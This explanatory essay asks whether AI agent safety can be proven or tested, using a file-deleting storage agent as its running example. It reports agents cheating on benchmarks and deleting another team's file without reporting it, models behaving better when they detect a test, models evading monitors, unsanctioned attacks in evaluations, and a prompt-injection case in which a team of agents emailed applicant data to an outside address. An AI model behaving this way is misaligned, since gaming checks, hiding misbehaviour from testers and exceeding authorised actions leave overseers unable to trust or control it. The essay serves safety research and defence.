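Even if every program halts, a general safety checker can still be impossible. Suppose a program receives the number of files in an account, n, runs M for n steps, and deletes the archive if M has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe for accounts of every size only if M never finishes. A checker for all such programs would therefore again solve the halting problem. The company also has to limit the size of the input, or prove something that holds for every size.

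Stopping the agent also doesn't stop the consequences of what it did. If the agent shortened a retention rule, the rule can still delete the finance folder overnight. The guarantee has to cover the period in which the damage could occur, which may be much longer than the agent's run.

If a program has a time limit of T steps, a checker can always run it for all T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and see whether it performs a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. His proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes before the time limit, its prediction is wrong. In his experiment with eight checkers, only the one that ran the program for the full T steps was right about the program written against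 it.

Even a finite question can take too long to answer in practice. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in 2^100 states, and going through them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A sandbox run also predicts the real run only if both receive the same inputs, but employees keep saving and deleting files while the storage agent works.

But a system that can carry out any computation may still have simple, provable properties. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use the results of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. The software that runs Python scripts is expressive in this sense, since no algorithm can predict for every script whether it will finish. If that software can't reach the storage account, though, no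 script it runs can delete the archive. One proof covers every script because it doesn't depend on what the script computes. Moon and Varshney's verified layer works the same way.

### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. He grants that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may be impossibly long. But he thinks a guarantee for AGI must hold for every finite configuration the system might turn itself into. To argue that this is a harder problem, he uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures.

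Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, does not rule out proofs of individual cases. Some statements are provably true in all finite structures. An engineer can prove that the copy-counting program is correct for any number of files without checking each number separately. The theorem would block the company only if it needed one method that worked for every conceivable requirement.

Gumbau Mezquita's main new result concerns self-modification, which he represents as a function Φ that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether Φ(x) matches x in having or lacking a given safety property. From this he concludes that even when x is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) will be.

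That conclusion does not follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, P is the property of producing an output for every input, and Φ changes a program so that it produces an output for at most the input 0. If the current version has P, the next version lacks it, so anyone with a certificate that the current version has P can predict that the next one won't. No algorithm can decide whether the current version has P, but the conclusion assumes that this is already known. The conclusion is true for some other kinds of self-modification, such as one where the next version is safe only if the old one finishes on an input that the certificate doesn't cover.

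The theorem's only restriction on Φ is also that a computer can always carry out the change. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the result may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes. The company could let the storage agent revise its notes about which folders are disposable but prevent it from changing the gatekeeper, so that the guarantee depends on a program that doesn't change. If the agent may replace larger parts of itself, the company can keep the old version running until it has verified the new one. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this takes time, and that without the delay, the new version acts before anyone has checked it.

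He also argues that a supervisor able to verify an AGI must itself be an AGI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that the supervisor has to work out the AGI's entire behaviour, which a simple proof checker doesn't need to do. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such a checker can be fast, but points out that the AGI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

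His last theorem covers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For any such verifier that approves a system whenever it sees only correct behaviour, he constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program. The proof for the addition program that Tegmark and Liu verified covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, which contradicts his claim that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour.

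### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt (an input designed to make an AI system break its rules). For the storage agent, such a prompt might be an instruction an attacker hid in a file.

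Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a checker that verifies proofs of statements about the prompts a policy blocks. The proof centres on the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many algorithms have length n or less, so if the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement must be true for some of them. But if the checker could confirm it for any blocked prompt, a short program could search through all proofs, find such a prompt and print it. For large n this program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement, so the checker can never confirm it. This is a version of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

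The statement that the checker can't confirm is about how briefly an algorithm can describe a prompt. A guardrail only has to determine whether to block the prompt, and every x in the proof is by definition a prompt that the policy blocks. Vassilev's argument applies equally to a policy that blocks every prompt, even though no adversarial prompt would get through. The proof therefore doesn't establish the conclusion that he and NIST draw from it.

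Vassilev adds a version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. Its proof has two cases. In one, the statement about x is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm it as a success. That failure gives no reason to think a harmful prompt will evade the checker.

Guardrails that interpret language may still be impossible to make perfect. Vassilev lists many ways to disguise a request, such as poetry, role play and pictures made of text characters, and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. That evidence alone is enough to support NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare for quick recovery. But Vassilev also counts restrictions on an agent's actions as guardrails, and some of those don't depend on interpreting language. If the storage agent's account has no permission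 to delete files or change retention rules, a prompt can't give it that permission, however it is worded.

### How rare safe systems are

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but that they would need such a list to produce the examples that teach a system to be safe. This is a real problem for a rule like "delete only what nobody needs", but much less of a problem for "never delete the last copy", which engineers can state and enforce without listing the situations in which it matters.

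Yao supports the argument with several theorems. The most solid one is about how long it takes to check that a policy is safe. He shows how to turn any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of its inputs. Checking arbitrary policies is therefore coNP-complete, so a fast method that worked for all of them would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Some safe policies may also have no short proof of safety, although a single bad input is enough to show that a policy is unsafe.

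This result concerns the hardest cases. Yao defends that focus by arguing that a capable AI searches for loopholes, which makes the hardest cases more likely. This argument is serious for an agent that already has its permissions. It is weaker against a gatekeeper that refuses unverified plans, because a plan too hard to verify never runs.

Yao's claims about rarity are weaker. In one theorem, he concludes that robustly safe policies have measure zero, so a network with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being safe. He illustrates this with 50,000 random policies, but 186 of them (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below his safety threshold of 0.01. If safe policies had measure zero, there should have been none. The proof assumes that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This is true of a network on the border between safe and unsafe,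 but not of one whose outputs stay far from the danger threshold on all permitted inputs.

Another theorem assumes that only one possible behaviour is safe. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a file, which gives 1,024 possible situations, and the storage agent must decide in each whether to delete. There are 2^1,024 possible policies, so if only one were safe, safe policies would be extremely rare. But if deletion is dangerous in ten of the situations and harmless in the others, one policy in 1,024 is safe. Rarity also matters less when people design a system than when they pick one at random. Programmers routinely write working programs, even though hardly any random string of characters is one.

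Yao also claims that training for capability generally makes a system less safe. He argues that capability comes from learning broad patterns, while safety depends on exceptions to them. Training may have this effect, but a storage agent that gets better at recognising duplicate files becomes both more useful and safer.

Yao ends with three options: limit systems to what people can verify, accept risk that nobody can rule out, or find new methods that make systems safe by construction. Supporters of guarantees already pursue the first and the third.

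### From worst cases to open-ended deployment

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more broadly that alignment with human values has no stable definition, that nobody can guarantee it in general even under a fixed definition, and that aligned systems could still harm society.

The theorems bear mainly on his second claim. He cites undecidability for general programs and the computational hardness of verifying neural networks, where checking even simple properties of some networks is NP-complete. He describes these as worst-case results that don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify, and he accepts that narrow problems, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, may be solvable. The theorems support the conclusion that no general procedure can certify every system, but they don't rule out a guarantee for some useful system on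 an open-ended task.

Großmann relies on other evidence for that stronger conclusion. Training optimises measurable stand-ins for what people want, and models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. A tiny failure rate can still cause many accidents if millions of people use the system. These are good reasons to distrust a claim that training has made a model safe, but they have little bearing on a gatekeeper whose proof covers any action the model might attempt.

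He replies to Dalrymple and colleagues that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. This objection matters more for the storage agent than undecidability does. The company can avoid the halting problem by accepting only lists of commands, but it would still have to know which software will act on its files overnight.

Großmann's third claim, that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, also doesn't depend on any theorem about computation. Suppose the company runs two storage agents, and each provably checks that another copy of a file exists before deleting one. If a file has two copies and both agents check at the same moment, each can find the other copy and delete a different one, leaving none. Both proofs are valid, but they rely on the assumption that nothing else removes files between the check and the deletion. The company can restore the guarantee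 by sending both agents' plans through one gatekeeper that handles them one at a time. It has no such control over the people and outside software that can also delete its files, so the proof has to allow for whatever they might do.

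## The case for testing and safety arguments instead of proof

To protect its finance folder, the company can keep a second copy that neither the agent nor the retention rules can reach, and practise restoring it. This doesn't require predicting what other people's software will do. Critics of formal guarantees think developers should focus mostly on measures like this, along with tests, monitoring and gradual release, because they already reduce harm, while developers may never find a proof that covers all the damage people care about.

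### Reliability without proof

Most of the software that people depend on has no proof of correctness. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that formal verification has been "a bit of a fringe pursuit" for decades, though he expects AI to change that. In 1996, Tony Hoare, a founder of program proof, published a paper asking how software had become so reliable without proofs. He credited well-managed design reviews, targeted tests, the removal of errors from products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering.

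The blog post *Software quality* (2018) discusses Hoare's paper and adds an economic argument. A single bug destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $300 million probe, but most bugs are inconsequential, and the post asks whether spending another billion dollars on formal verification would have been a realistic alternative. Verification might not even have helped, because one ground program produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric, and a separate proof about each program could have missed the mismatch.

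This record is weaker evidence about AI agents, because engineers can't review a network's weights the way they review the design of ordinary software. An agent that searches for the most efficient plan is also more likely to hit a rare flaw than a user who does the same few things every day.

### Hatfield-Dodds's critique

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he quite likes formal verification but objects to the claims some researchers make about it. He has maintained Hypothesis, a tool used by about a million developers that tests Python programs on generated inputs and can also verify some programs.

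One proposal Hatfield-Dodds criticizes is Tegmark and Omohundro's, that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify formally that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and the proof would have to go down to quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds likens this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The criticism is convincing for that specification, but a machine that only had to refuse sequences on a fixed list would need no new biology. The storage gatekeeper's proof is likewise feasible because it covers much less than "safe".

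His objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' framework is more general. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, so he thinks the framework moves the problem without solving it. He would rather developers do threat modelling directly, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Threat modelling has the same weakness, though. If nobody at the company remembers the overnight retention rule, it will be missing from both the list of threats and the world model. A formal model does have an advantage if somebody remembers the rule, because a computer can check how it interacts with every plan the agent might propose. The separate backup helps whether or not anyone remembers the rule.

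Hatfield-Dodds also expects systems restricted to provable behaviour to lose to unrestricted ones. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, which is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with verified code. A gatekeeper keeps the network but still gives up some performance. In the earlier example, the verified plan saved 20 percent of the bill, while a competitor whose agent deletes freely might save the full third until something goes wrong. There is little direct evidence on this because ARIA cancelled its planned test.

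A third proposal is to have AI write verified software and to use that software in place of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI writing verified software but considers the replacement unstable. Anyone can ask a tool which action would be best, have it answer as a series of commands, and run those in a loop, which makes the tool an agent. A program that only recommends deletions would become the storage agent as soon as an administrator connected its output to the delete command. Verified software would therefore not remove the need to make the AI itself behave well. He still wants verification used alongside other methods.

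Großmann adds that waiting for a complete technical solution could delay measures that people already need. He favours continuous monitoring of deployed systems over one-time certification. His argument is partly about scarce money and specialists, and it will be weaker if proofs come to require little of either.

### How a safety case works

Developers who don't offer a proof still need to justify releasing a system. One way is to write a safety case, which British operators of offshore oil and gas installations have had to do since the 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case starts with a top claim that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks this down into sub-claims that together are meant to imply it, and supports each with evidence. Reviewers then look for weak evidence and for ways the top claim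 could be false even if every sub-claim is true.

For the storage agent, the top claim might be: "Over the next year, this version of the agent will permanently destroy a needed file in fewer than one in 10,000 jobs in this account." The company could support it like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a needed file in at most 1 job in 1,000 | 3,000 clean trial jobs | Real jobs differ from the trials, or the agent acts differently when it detects a trial |
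| A monitor stops 9 in 10 wrong deletions | Staff planted 500 wrong deletions, and the monitor missed 50 | Real mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones |
| Every deleted file stays recoverable for a year | The agent has no credentials for the backup, and staff restore sample files every month | Somebody changes the permissions |
| Staff ask for 4 in 5 needed files within that year | Records of past requests | Some files, such as tax records, matter only years later |

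The company also releases the agent in stages. The agent may work on 1 percent of the files for a month, then 10 percent, and then all of them. Each stage begins only if the previous one went well. This way, an early mistake affects fewer files, and the company gathers evidence from real jobs.

Under these sub-claims, a file is permanently lost only if the agent wrongly deletes it, the monitor misses the deletion and nobody asks for the file within a year. If these failures are independent, the probability per job is at most

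1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50,000

That meets the target of one in 10,000, but the failures probably have a common cause. If the agent wrongly classifies a file as rubbish, the monitor may do the same, especially if both are language models, and the reason may be that nobody has opened the file for years. In the worst case, every wrong deletion gets past both remaining layers, and the bound is one in 1,000, ten times the target. The company could respond by keeping all tax and legal records for seven years, however the agent classifies them.

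A safety case can also include proofs. The company might prove that the agent's credentials can't alter the backup, and use tests for the sub-claims it can't formalise. Supporters of safety cases disagree with stricter advocates of proof mainly about whether evidence other than proof can ever be good enough for a dangerous system.

### What current tests measure

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case that closely resembles the storage job, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another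 team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

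The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, so a test like this can help a company choose an agent. The order among the leaders is less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

Even the best score is well short of what the storage job requires. At a cheating rate of 0.8 percent per job, the chance of at least one case in 100 independent jobs would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55 percent. The company can't use that as a forecast, because its jobs aren't a random sample of Gray Swan's scenarios and many forms of cheating don't destroy anything. An agent may also delete the wrong file by mistake, which a cheating benchmark isn't designed to count.

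Two tests can also rank the same models in opposite order. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt.

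Both results can be correct, since the scenarios differed, but a safety case that cited only the result of zero would have been badly misleading. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Tests of single agents can miss what happens in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94 percent when the record showed the cheat had been accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. If the company ran several storage agents with a shared log, it would have to test them together.

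Evaluators also have to notice the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and so plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a high score may sometimes reflect a loophole rather than ability.

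Reports from real use can reveal failures that the tests left out. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user-reported incidents. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions. Of all 3,607, it rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports and, like Zhong and colleagues' collection, they don't give a failure rate.

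### Agents that recognise a test

A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on signs that it is in a test. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI's system card for its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of the older model's samples at high reasoning effort.

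A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a safety case only if it changes what the model does, and OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covers only one environment, and the author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the storage agent responded in the same way, trials in an account named "agent-test" could show it cheating about a fifth as often as it would in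 real use.

METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, offers a more optimistic argument. It noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this. If OpenAI could detect those tendencies, METR argued, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. This is reasonable if the worse tendencies are no better hidden than the milder ones, but it becomes less convincing as models get better at recognising tests and evading monitors.

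### Two agents that no test can separate

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns this worry into a formal objection. A hypothesis θ describes how an agent would behave in every possible situation. The policy π_θ(a | h, z) gives the probability of each action a, given the interaction history h and any other information z that the agent has. An evaluation E can observe only a finite set of histories. The agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal Z that carries some information about E, even if the signal doesn't identify the test with certainty.

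Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results D the same probability:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all D

Suppose one storage agent always checks for another copy before it deletes a file, and a second checks only when the account looks like a trial, for example because all the files have the same creation date. Both behave identically in the trials. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two hypotheses after the trials are the prior odds multiplied by P_θ(D)/P_θ′(D), which is 1. The company therefore learns nothing about which agent it has from its 3,000 clean jobs, and running 3 million would not help.

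Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that such a system can exist. The model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but not when the prompt only implied the same intent. He used ordinary fine-tuning, without harmful content or adversarial prompts. Because he trained the model to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how often normal training produces this behavior. The Fable 5.2 experiment is more relevant to that question, though much less thorough.

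The theorem limits what tests can prove about an agent's general disposition. Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests remain useful for finding failures and measuring compliance under the tested conditions. He concludes that stronger claims require evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as evidence about the model's internal workings.

An agent might behave well only when it can tell it is being tested, so the company testing it can try to remove the signs of a test. It could give the agent real jobs in the live account and hold its commands in a queue until somebody has reviewed them. An agent that can't distinguish this from normal operation can't choose to behave better during the trial. Staged release helps for a similar reason, because its evidence comes from actual use. However, the agent may notice that its queued commands take effect late, and in a staged release its behaviour may change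 only once it has access to all the files.

The company can also rely on sub-claims that hold for both agents. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a related limit for a verifier whose observations can't distinguish a safe state of the world from an unsafe one. Such a verifier can't be both reliable and useful, since any rule that lets it approve more actions in the safe state also makes it approve more in the unsafe one. The paper points out that designers can still operate safely by making the unsafe state unreachable, or by having the verifier allow only actions that are acceptable in both states. Whichever storage agent the company has, moving a file to a cheaper tier is acceptable. Deleting a file is also acceptable if the separate backup holds a copy and the company keeps that copy for as long as anyone might need it.

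This reply works, but if the company can't exclude the second agent, the trial jobs add little to the safety case, which then depends on the backup and the permissions. Such a case is fairly easy to make for files, but it would be much harder for an agent that sends emails or spends money, because no backup can undo those actions.

### What frameworks and laws require

As of December 2026, the leading developers' safety frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the model with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The standard for safeguards is qualitative. In its system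 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described safeguards as intended to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", without giving a probability.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to the approach in this section. Since September 2025, the company has said that it reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. The case has to show that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level, which is again a matter of judgement rather than a numerical threshold.

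California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must describe how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a specified kind. The law doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident. If a storage agent destroyed one company's archive, the damage would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

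The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, don't apply yet. They require providers to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable" and to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.

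Those thresholds are the closest any of these frameworks and laws comes to requiring a quantitative guarantee. The AI Act doesn't set their values, and a provider can meet them with a failure rate measured in tests, which is a weaker guarantee than Dalrymple and colleagues want.

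## The case for proving limits on what the system can touch

If the storage agent's account has no permission to delete files, the company doesn't need to know how often the agent would try to delete files it shouldn't, or whether it behaves well only in trials. Some researchers want to build guarantees on this principle. They treat the AI model as completely unpredictable and prove that the ordinary software around it lets through only acceptable actions.

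Moon and Varshney call their version "containment verification." They compare it to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop under gravity when the operators lose control, stopping the reaction regardless of what went wrong.

### A model that may output anything

An agent's model runs inside a framework, a program that passes text to the model and carries out the actions it requests. Moon and Varshney's proof treats the model as a procedure with no body, declared only to return a value of the type Action, which lists the kinds of action the framework accepts. Under this approach, called havoc semantics, the proof has to hold for every value of that type, whether it comes from a confused model, one under an attacker's control or one far more capable than any that exists today.

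For the storage agent, the type might contain four kinds of action: list(folder), back_up(item), delete(item) and stop. The model can't send the framework an instruction to edit a retention rule, because no value of the type represents that instruction.

The proof compares two state machines, which are mathematical descriptions of how a system's state changes with each action. The concrete machine describes how the framework handles actions and what internal records it keeps. The abstract machine leaves out most of this detail and describes how the framework should behave. In each step, a machine in state s receives an action a, produces an event e such as a deletion, and moves to state s′. If the framework refuses the action, the event has no outside effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true when the step is acceptable.

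The concrete machine refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

1. The machines start in matching states.
2. Whenever their states match and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, so that their new states match too.
3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

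Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem also assumes that the abstract machine satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions. It follows that the concrete machine does too. For any sequence the model might produce, the machines start in matching states, and by condition 2 the abstract machine can follow the concrete one through the whole sequence. Each abstract step is acceptable by assumption, so by condition 3 each concrete step is too.

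They checked the proof in Dafny and applied it to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with an interface that has four kinds of action. The verified version reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny translates the verified program into Python. When they ran the Python program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

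### A valid proof that checks nothing

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and built three checks to catch bad ones. The first confirms that the Dafny code is well formed. The second removes most of the proof's content and confirms that Dafny then rejects it. The third has a language model insert a plausible mistake into the proof, which Dafny should also reject.

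They tried this twice on each of two agent workflows, once showing the language model the workflow's code while it wrote the safety property and once not. Dafny verified each path through the workflows in 2.5 seconds or less. All four runs passed every check, but one produced a proof with a serious gap.

The agent in that workflow looks up documents and may read only those on an approved list. The template for the safety property had a field for tool calls but none for documents. Without access to the code, the language model recorded each document as a tool call, so the proof checked documents against an approved list. When the model had access to the code, it left the tool-call field empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because the record contained no calls, and the proof put no limit on which documents the agent could read.

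The checks missed this because they alter the proof without testing whether each safety property applies to anything. The company could make the same mistake by proving that every deletion in a log has a backup, when the program never writes deletions to the log. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each property covers at least one case that can occur. This would detect an empty log, but not a log that omits only some deletions.

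### A rule about backups and a rule about needs

Suppose the company wants to prove that the storage agent never deletes an item without a verified backup. The policy could be:

if e = deleted(i), then backup(i) = content(i) in state s

When the program receives delete(i), it locks the item so nobody can change it, compares it with its backup, and deletes it only if the two are identical. The engineer proves the policy by checking each kind of action. Listing, backing up and stopping delete nothing. The program either refuses a delete request or carries it out after the comparison succeeds. If back_up only adds copies, no action can remove or overwrite a backup, so a deleted item's backup also survives everything the agent does later.

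Small details can break this proof. To save time, the program might compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files' contents. Two different files can in principle have the same checksum, so the concrete machine could delete a file when the abstract machine would not, and condition 2 would fail. The engineer could assume that different files never share a checksum. That is reasonable for a good checksum, but the assumption becomes part of the trusted base.

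The engineer can't prove "never delete anything people need" in this way, because nothing in the program's state determines whether an accountant will ask for a particular file next March. Moon and Varshney restrict their method to policies about actions, events and recorded state. The company could add a field called "needed" and have a language model fill it in. The proof would then show that the program deletes only files labelled as unneeded, but the program could still delete a needed file if the model labelled it wrongly. A field recording the owner's approval has the same weakness, though owners may make fewer mistakes than the model.

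The backup rule protects people from many of these mistakes at a moderate price. Suppose the company pays $30,000 a month for 1,500 terabytes of storage, or $20 per terabyte, and backups cost $4 per terabyte a month. To save $10,000 a month, the agent could delete 500 terabytes without backing them up. With backups, it saves only $16 per terabyte and has to delete 625. The company then pays $2,500 a month for the backups until somebody decides which ones people still need and deletes the rest.

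### Shields that look ahead

Researchers were blocking learning systems' unsafe actions well before language models became agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

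In one example, the agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and learns to use as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the water could reach 100 litres before the agent is allowed to close it. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

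To find such actions in advance, Alshiekh and colleagues set up a game between the agent and its environment. Each game state g combines the current state of the safety rule with that of a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm calculates the winning region W, which contains all states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. If δ(g, l, a) is the next state after observation l and action a, the shield permits these actions:

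{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

A shield that uses a world model can prevent damage that a check on the immediate action would miss. For example, if the model included the software that applies retention rules overnight, the shield could stop the storage agent from shortening a rule in the afternoon. Like any guarantee that relies on a world model, this one no longer holds if the environment does something the model excludes. Moon and Varshney's approach needs less modelling because its policy covers only what passes through the framework, but it can miss what happens afterwards.

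Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two small grid worlds, a driving simulation and an Atari game. In these tasks, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. But the tank's game had only 602 states. A company's storage account has far more, and engineers would have to simplify it without leaving out any behaviour that could lead to damage.

### Separating instructions from data

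CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It controls where the agent's instructions can come from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one language model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a data policy, such as one that sends private information to the wrong person.

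A file in the storage account that contains the sentence "delete the archive" can't add a deletion to the program, because the planning model never reads the file. The file can still affect which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program deletes every folder that the second model classifies as disposable, a misleading file name or an ordinary mistake by that model could cause a wrong deletion. CaMeL therefore prevents accidents in which planted text adds a new action, but not those in which the agent misjudges a file while carrying out its original plan.

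*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also identifies gaps in CaMeL's data tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much. The paper introduces LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proves in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that LLMbda's tracking has no such gaps. The theorem still allows a program to reveal some information by whether it finishes.

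CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, that leaked data even though the guarantee held for each agent. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent put the summary, which included the planted text, into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated all of this as trusted and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

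The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the separate channels.

### How many tasks CaMeL prevents

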